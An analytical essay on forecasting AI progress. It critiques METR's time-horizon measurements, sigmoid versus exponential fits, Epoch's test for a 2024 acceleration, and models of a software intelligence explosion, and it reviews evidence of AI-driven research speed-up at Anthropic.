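Senator describes three ways the boom could end. Disillusioned sponsors could withdraw, as they did from expert systems. Expectations could settle gradually as people learn what the technology does well. Or the technology could meet expectations and transform the economy. He considers the gradual path more likely and hopes for it, but he gives no probabilities, and a comparison with one earlier boom isn't enough to estimate them.

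Leading developers still raise money based on expectations for models they haven't built. Their revenue gives them protection that Edinburgh in 1973 and the Lisp-machine companies in 1987 lacked, but it might not cover the next, much larger training run.

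## METR's time horizon, fitted as an exponential and as a sigmoid

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons. Many forecasters treat those horizons as the best evidence of exponential progress, and METR itself fits them with an exponential that doubles about every seven months. The sigmoid had already passed its inflection point, after which growth slows. The paper based its argument on a series of measurements, whereas most people who predicted that AI would hit a wall were reacting to one disappointing model.

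### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, writing a program to convert data files, takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

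Researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no successful attempts.

Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the system's success rate p on tasks of length t:

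p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about 1.2 hours when h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. This curve describes a single system and is separate from the sigmoid that Ge and his coauthors fitted to the horizons of many systems over time.

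In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. If the trend continued, the horizon would pass one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) explains that a horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human hours, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work on its own. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had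 mixed results on the rest.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks. The table shows horizons on both versions because Ge and his coauthors used the older one. Most of the figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which compares the two suites. A dash marks a figure missing from that comparison.

| System | Release | Horizon on 170 tasks, minutes | Horizon on 228 tasks, minutes |
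|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 0.03 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | on METR's chart from May 2026 | – | at least 960 |

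The last figure, 16 hours, is METR's lower bound, as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). The suite had too few difficult tasks. None is longer than 30 hours, and people had timed only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more. METR (2026) had already called the suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, and when it added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's fitting rule leaves such systems out of the trend. Other studies have followed this rule, including *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which is about coding agents.

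Even the figure for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the analysis. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) recalculated its horizon of 12 hours in several ways:

- Using only the tasks METR has kept private cuts it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 did very well on a few published research tasks, though Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them.
- Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success cuts it to nine hours. A better record gives a lower horizon because the logistic curve no longer has to allow for odd failures on easy tasks, so it can fall more steeply.
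- Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might cut it by about 30%, but the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these, often a factor of two in either direction. It had also just corrected a mistake in its formula that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 719-minute figure reflects this correction, while the earlier figures in the table predate it.

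The doubling time is much more reliable than any single horizon. If METR overestimated every task length by 50%, all the horizons would be too long by the same factor, and the line on the logarithmic chart would move up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by reanalysing how long people took on the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but no variation moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and change the slope.

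### A sigmoid past its midpoint

Ge and his coauthors fitted an ordinary S-curve to the time horizons of fifteen leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They chose the ceiling, steepness and inflection date that gave the smallest squared error in minutes. The fitted inflection date was 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a fit of this kind put it far in the future.

An S-curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. The horizon was 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve should be at about 103 minutes at the inflection point in early June. That puts the ceiling near 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

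The evidence for an inflection came from a handful of models. The horizon grew by 0.75 minutes a day between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, by 0.39 minutes a day between o3 and GPT-5, and by 0.34 minutes a day between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One would expect absolute gains to fall like this after an inflection point.

But METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. On the same 170 tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, 40% above the implied ceiling of 206. METR's confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this measurement alone could not rule out that ceiling. But the horizon grew by about 1.4 minutes a day from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, faster than in any of the earlier intervals, which removed the pattern that the inflection date depended on.

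### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

The single sigmoid gives no reason why progress should slow, so Ge and colleagues add a model that does. They treat a system's ability as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger networks. The other is the training in reasoning that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In their equation,

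h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

and each technology follows its own sigmoid. The fit puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning took off just as gains from larger models were running out, and the two S-curves together looked like one exponential. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

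They support the idea with a theorem about any number of technologies. Suppose ability is the product of k equally steep sigmoids, with inflection points at times α, 2α and so on up to kα. Well before its inflection point, each sigmoid grows roughly like e^x, where x is time. With three of them, ability at first grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, per unit of time. After the first levels off the factor is e², about 7, then e, and after the last it is 1. Between the first and last inflection points, the product is approximately

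exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²),

and after the last it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

The theorem is correct but fits METR's data worse than the discussion around it suggests. Since the number of technologies still growing can only fall, the product always bends downwards on a logarithmic chart. METR's series has bent slightly upwards, with a shorter doubling time for models released since 2024. The fitted equation can bend upwards because the 1 inside its bracket lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and then add to the growth rate. The theorem has no such term, so it doesn't apply to the equation that Ge and colleagues fitted.

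In both cases the plateau follows from the assumption that no further technology arrives after the last one on the list. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model builds in the need for new breakthroughs, and that only people who know the field can judge whether another on the scale of reasoning is coming. If new sigmoids kept arriving endlessly, their product would become Kurzweil's cascade. The second inflection date is also very uncertain, because only about half of the fifteen models use reasoning and the date lies more than six months after the release of the newest.

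### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by mean squared error. The last column of the table shows its square root, which is a typical error in minutes. A spline is a flexible curve made of joined pieces.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
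| Base × reasoning, both splines | 512 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve fitted to minimise that error. METR fitted its line to minimise squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-technology models to the successes and failures on individual tasks. They concede that these differences make the comparison unfair, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

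Squared error in minutes gives little weight to the early models. For example, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 206 minutes and an inflection on 6 June 2025 can pass through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes and still fit earlier models badly. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about five seconds, when METR measured 5.4 minutes, and GPT-2 a horizon of three millionths of a second instead of two seconds. Yet the error for GPT-4 is only 5.3 minutes, which adds no more to the total squared error than a 3% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the squared error were calculated in logarithms, the GPT-4 error would add about 19,000 times as much as the 3% error.

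A fit in logarithms has the opposite weakness and can hide a recent slowdown. Between GPT-2 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon doubled about twelve times. If progress had recently slowed enough to leave the newest model 30% below the line, the shortfall would be only half a doubling out of twelve. METR's R² of 0.98 therefore shows that growth was roughly exponential over seven years, but it is weak evidence about the last six months.

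I think logarithms are still the better choice, because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. The confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, while GPT-4's runs from 2.5 to 10.3. A curve that typically comes within five minutes of figures this uncertain is probably fitting some of the noise. The intervals overstate the problem a little, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon and barely changes their relative positions.

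### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

METR gives a more general reason for not fitting S-curves. While growth still looks exponential, it says, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different" ceilings. The formula for an S-curve shows why. If E is the value that the initial exponential would have reached by a given date and K is the ceiling, the S-curve's value h satisfies

1/h = 1/K + 1/E.

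As long as E is much smaller than K, the ceiling term has little effect. The next table shows two S-curves that start near a horizon of one hour and initially double every six months. One has a ceiling of 40 hours (a working week) and the other has a ceiling of 2,000 hours (a working year).

| Years after a one-hour horizon | Ceiling of 40 hours | Ceiling of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
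| 1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 11 | 16 |
| 3 | 25 | 62 |
| 4 | 35 | 227 |
| 5 | 38 | 677 |

The two curves differ by 9% after one year and by about 30% after two, still well within METR's usual margin of a factor of two. By year five, the higher curve is almost 18 times as high as the lower one.

The same formula can estimate the ceiling from a measurement. Suppose the exponential would have reached 4.0 hours by now. A measured horizon of 3.6 hours implies a ceiling of 36 hours, 3.8 implies 76 hours, 3.9 implies 156 hours, and 4.0 implies no ceiling. A change of about 5% in a single measurement can double the estimated ceiling, and METR's measurements are much less precise than that.

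The estimate becomes reliable only after the inflection point, when absolute gains have been shrinking for some time. Ge and colleagues believed the trend had reached that stage, so their fit was not unreasonable in principle. But a random pause in exponential growth also makes gains shrink for a while.

### The models that came next

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper. The model's horizon of 719 minutes was three and a half times the sigmoid's implied ceiling. However, METR measured Opus 4.6 on the newer suite, where GPT-5 had scored 55% higher than on the old one. Raising the ceiling by 55% to adjust for this gives about 320 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon was still more than twice the adjusted ceiling, and its horizon on the private tasks alone, 431 minutes, was also above it. Mythos Preview then reached at least three times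 the adjusted ceiling.

Astral Codex Ten puts the paper first in a list of mistaken sigmoids, ahead of the solar forecasts that kept predicting a plateau. The mockery is a little harsh, since Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said that later data should decide between the curves. However, the single sigmoid failed that test almost immediately.

METR's original trend was also too low. METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days on the older suite. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes to 228 minutes by the time of Opus 4.6, or about 350 after the same adjustment. The actual figure was twice that. So the new models are strong evidence against a ceiling of three or four hours, but they don't show that the seven-month doubling was right.

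The model of base ability and reasoning is harder to judge. Its forecasts for early 2026 were also close to METR's original trend, so they were too low by a similar amount. But it did not predict a plateau until the second half of the year, when METR's old task suite could no longer measure the best systems.

Ge and colleagues later presented the work at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The February version had the subtitle "A Competing Hypothesis". The conference version, *Position*, has the much firmer title "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", although its abstract still says the aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. Such forecasts are fragile, but fifteen data points and an assumed end to breakthroughs are too little to support the firmer title.

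### Whether equal multiples are equal progress

A different criticism concerns the unit of measurement. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's results for 26 systems.

They used item-response theory, a method that examiners developed for marking tests. In this method, a system's chance of success at a task depends on the gap between the system's ability and the task's difficulty, and both are estimated from which systems succeeded at which tasks. Nguyen and Fithian then compared each task's estimated difficulty with the time it takes people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with time over most of the range, but was nearly flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes.

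A system that improves slightly can therefore pass through this flat stretch very quickly, so the step from 3 to 30 minutes is easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's chart, going from 4 to 15 minutes looks like almost two doublings, but the chance of success rises only a little on tasks of any length. To check their method, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their method beat the usual logistic fit on all twelve of their measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lie in or near the flat stretch. For the strongest systems the two methods nearly agree, so the correction gives little support to either side in the dispute over the sigmoid.

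Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, which they call "entirely empirical". Their results suggest why it looks so regular. When they rescaled each system's estimated ability and plotted it directly, the points matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than the corrected horizons did. METR's straight line may therefore reflect ability rising at a steady pace, which the logistic formula converts into ever longer human times.

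This makes a future plateau harder to interpret. Nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for tasks of more than 30 hours. If it barely rises, a small gain in ability could take the horizon from a week to several months. If it rises steeply, the horizon could level off in an S-curve while ability continued to rise as before.

### Longer tasks and ordinary work

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, months after the model of base ability and reasoning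 had predicted a plateau.

AI systems did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can check, which is much harder to do for work that depends on judgement. A single round of measurements can't show whether AI is improving more slowly at such work or just started from a lower level.

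Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in ordinary work. He cites figures released by OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI, where the tasks AI completes are far shorter than METR's trend implies. He adds that the 80%-success time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

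METR's earlier results explain part of the difference in level. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, and that AI performance matched the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to Opus 4.6, its 12-hour time horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work by an experienced employee. They also found that AI did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback.

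However, they did not find slower improvement on the messier tasks, so Naam's claim about growth is the more important one. The company data covers only four months, and staff may give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. A fair test would give successive models the same sample of ordinary work, with the human times fixed in advance.

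## The acceleration of 2024 and the thresholds in AI forecasts

METR's time horizons grew more than twice as fast among models released since 2024 as over the whole series since 2019. Some forecasters conclude that AI progress sped up in 2024 and extend only the newer trend. Others expect a further change once AI can do the work of the people who build it. Forecasters can look for the 2024 change in existing data, but the argument for the later one has to rest on a model of how research works.

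### Two lines through seventeen points

Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend of its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only the 17 that had beaten every earlier model.

Epoch then used least squares to fit two straight lines that meet at a break date. It tried 5,000 candidate break dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the dates, and the one with the smallest squared error was 8 April 2024. The yearly gain rose from 8.3 points before that date to 15.5 after it, an increase of about 85%, which Epoch rounds up to 90% in its headline.

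To test this result, Epoch resampled the models at random and repeated the fit. The 90% interval was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, which add a penalty for each extra number estimated from the data. Lower values are better. Two lines scored 43.6 on AIC, compared with 48.8 for one line, and 47.0 on BIC, compared with 50.4. Across 2,000 resampled sets of points, two lines scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

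### The cost of choosing the date afterwards

The ordinary test for a break assumes that the analyst chose the date before seeing the data. Epoch's AIC figures imply that adding a second line reduced the squared error by about 42%. If Epoch had chosen 8 April 2024 in advance, a steady trend with random errors would have produced an improvement that large only about 0.7% of the time.

But Epoch searched for the date of the acceleration. Even a steady trend has stretches that look slow or fast by chance, and a search will find the point where a slow stretch gives way to a fast one. Long-wave researchers face the same problem when they report the highest peak in a spectrum. Because neighbouring dates fit almost equally well, 5,000 candidate dates count as far fewer than 5,000 separate tries, though still more than one.

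To correct for this, an analyst generates thousands of artificial series, each with a single straight trend and as much scatter as the real data, and searches each one for its best break in the same way. The real break is significant at the 5% level if it improves the fit more than the best breaks in 95% of the artificial series do. For common cases, analysts can use tables that the econometrician Donald Andrews published in 1993.

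For two joined lines and 17 evenly spaced points, adjusting for the search over break dates raises the probability from 0.7% to about 4% by an approximate calculation, roughly the effect of six independent tries. The evidence for a break narrowly survives this correction. AIC and BIC don't fully account for the search, because they count the break date as just one extra parameter. The true probability may be higher still, because the calculation assumes independent errors, but each of Epoch's points is a record, and an unusually good model delays the next one.

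### A bend, a jump or a mixture

Epoch AI didn't compare its two lines with a smooth curve that steepens gradually. In other work, it tested several shapes by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models described those three best. Performance jumped once with reasoning models, which then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

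A sudden jump may explain why Epoch's whole interval for the break falls before September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Epoch's two lines have to meet, so a jump makes the fitted break earlier. With slopes of 8 and 14 points a year, a three-point jump in September would move the break back by about six months, to March.

Growth in a total can also speed up while each part grows at a steady rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in the part of 2026 he had figures for. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, both fairly steadily.

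Suppose one company starts with revenue of 6 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.4-fold in the first year, 5.6-fold in the second and 7.2-fold in the third. Much as in Hanson's sum of growth modes, the combined growth rate levels off near tenfold as the second company comes to dominate. Reasoning models already hold the top scores on Epoch's index. If their arrival caused the 2024 break, most of the effect has already happened, and the break gives no reason to expect a further speed-up.

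### Three doubling times from one chart

METR's January 2026 measurements gave three different doubling times, depending on the first year of data. METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or 31.3 times as long, which takes 4.97 doublings. The table multiplies this number by each doubling time. Its last row uses a doubling time of four months, a figure from later in 2026.

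| Data used | Doubling time, days | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | February 2027 |
| Later readings | about 122 | July 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the forecast by more than 17 months. An error in the starting horizon matters less. If the true horizon were half the 320 minutes assumed, the forecast date would be one doubling time later, which is three months on the fastest trend and six and a half months on the slowest.

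Three later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four. All three draw on METR's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

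Four months is still a better basis than 88.6 days, because the faster figure came from less than two years of data and was calculated before METR corrected its formula. But a trend that starts in 2019 includes years before reasoning models existed. Forecasters have to judge whether data from those years still reflect how AI improves, because they can't calculate it from the trend.

### How shrinking doublings produce a date

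*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which the rate of progress changes. Its threshold is a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs as well as a leading developer's best engineers but much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, this AI arrives in March 2027 and then speeds up the research that produces its successors. The later AI Futures Model uses a similar threshold, an "automated coder" that could replace all of a developer's programmers.

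Both forecasts use METR's time horizon to estimate when AI will cross the threshold, and both allow for the doubling time to shrink as the horizon grows. In one version of the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

A constant percentage cut of this kind always leads to a finite date. Let the first doubling take D months and let each later one be shorter by a fraction q. The total time for all the doublings is

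S = D + D(1 − q) + D(1 − q)² + …

Everything after the first term is the same series multiplied by (1 − q), so S = D + (1 − q)S, which gives S = D/q. If the first doubling takes four months and q is 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The table shows how long a given number of doublings takes.

| Doublings completed | Constant four months | Each 10% shorter | Each 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
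| 5 | 20 months | 16 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months | 21 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months | 26 months |
| Infinitely many | never | 40 months | 27 months |

This is hyperbolic growth, and if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the curve is the simple hyperbola behind von Foerster's doomsday. An infinite time horizon is easier to interpret than an infinite population. It means that an AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. That is conceivable, because someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one.

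The date depends almost entirely on q, which is very hard to measure. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, the singularity is 80 months away, and if each takes 15% less, it is 27 months away. By the fifth doubling, the doubling time would have fallen from four months to 3.3 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. METR's horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two, or one doubling, so a forecaster could easily miss the difference until quite late.

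### When better software makes better researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a reason why doubling times might shrink. It uses a higher threshold than an automated coder, namely an AI that can do every part of AI research and development, from choosing the questions to testing the results. Forethought holds the amount of hardware fixed to set aside the slow process of building chips. It then asks whether better software, including algorithms, training methods and data, could sustain an acceleration by itself.

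Crossing the threshold would speed up research immediately, because a developer could run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Later progress would depend on two opposing effects. Better software produces more and better AI researchers, but improving it uses up the easier discoveries.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling efficiency then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). But twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the previous one.

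- If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, close to the rate in *AI 2027*.
- If r is 1, the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential.
- If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer and progress fades.

A software explosion thus requires r to be above 1. In past data, this means software must have improved faster than research effort grew.

Forethought estimates the first of these rates from studies of efficiency, meaning how little computing power an AI needs to reach a given level of performance. One analysis found that efficiency in training language models doubles every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. An informal analysis of the cost of running them found a doubling time of 3.6 months. Forethought uses an estimate of about six months. It measures research effort by the number of human researchers, which has grown more slowly, and concludes that r is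 probably above 1.

Headcount is a doubtful measure of research effort, because AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Suppose that each year the number of researchers grows by 50%, their computing power grows fourfold and software efficiency grows fourfold. If effort is measured by headcount alone, r is 3.4. If researchers and computing power contribute equally, r falls to about 1.5. But with hardware fixed, only the researchers' half of the effort would grow, so the relevant figure is half of r, or about 0.77. Progress would then fade, because this is below the threshold of 1.

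Forethought answers that more efficient software also lets a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. That strengthens the loop, but past efficiency gains had the same effect, so past research effort must have grown faster than the number of chips. In this example, counting the effect in both periods gives an r of about 0.87. Different assumptions would put it above 1. The conclusion depends on how much computing power contributes to discovery, which a count of researchers does not measure.

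Another obstacle is that each new generation of models can take months to train, though Forethought expects efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Not all software improves quickly, either. In a broad study of algorithms that Forethought cites, nearly half of the classes had seen almost no gain in efficiency over several decades.

### Thorstad's objections

Harris (2024), in *Summary*, sets out the philosopher David Thorstad's case against a rapid intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, that the slowest component of research can hold back the rest, and that physical and financial limits eventually constrain progress. He also doubts that more computing power produces much more intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, roughly a 33-million-fold increase, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

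Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argued that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent system. Thorstad replies that this may hold at some moments in history, but an explosion requires it to hold repeatedly.

In the discussion below Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla replied with an argument like Davidson's, that growth can be hyperbolic despite diminishing returns if output can buy more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He added that an economy growing ten times as fast as today's has accelerated once but need not keep accelerating. Crossing Forethought's threshold likewise brings an immediate gain, but continuing acceleration requires r to be above 1.

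Moore's law, Thorstad's example of diminishing returns, satisfies that condition. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21 times in that period, which gives an r of roughly 5. Ideas became harder to find, but far too slowly to stop a loop in which chips did the research. For the American economy as a whole, Roodman's figure for the difficulty of research corresponds to an r of only about one quarter. Diminishing returns therefore don't settle the question in general, and answering it requires data on AI research.

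His doubt about intelligence is harder to answer. If every doubling of software efficiency adds the same amount of ability, ability still grows faster as the doublings speed up. But twenty doublings, which raise efficiency about a millionfold, would add only twenty equal gains in ability, and the explosion could reach a physical limit before those gains amounted to much.

On bottlenecks, another participant argued that developers can usually work around a shortage. When data runs out, for instance, they can design algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. This is a good reply for AI development today, when computing power is growing quickly, but it is less convincing in Forethought's scenario, where the amount of hardware is fixed.

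### Evidence from inside Anthropic

By 2026 Anthropic was trying to measure the feedback directly. Its safety policy includes a threshold that Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on this risk and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the report for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

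Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold. Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

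METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

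| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

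The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 is important. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' models. Infobae also reports that METR warns growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. If METR chose October 2025 as the dividing line because the scores bend there, its interval is too narrow, for the same reason that Epoch's break looked stronger than it was.

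METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and this estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, slightly below the twofold threshold. METR considers the estimate very uncertain, and readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

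Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gives these informal polls very little weight. Anthropic's contributors were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that researchers' effective output had at least doubled, assuming that the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

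Taken at face value, the staff estimate would imply a severe bottleneck. If AI makes part of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall pace doubles if the unchanged part originally took about 45% of the time. Even if AI made the first part instantaneous, progress would be only 2.2 times as fast as before. It could speed up further only if AI also took over or shortened the remaining work, such as waiting for experiments. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it is not confident of this.

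Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, as rated by its own models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. Zvi considers the acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But the share cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow, and the last few per cent may contain the hardest work.

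Naam takes the opposite view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The public record falls between these two views. Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, with no second break as strong as the one METR found at Anthropic. Unreleased models may explain some of the difference, since METR's data included three that were better than any Anthropic had released.

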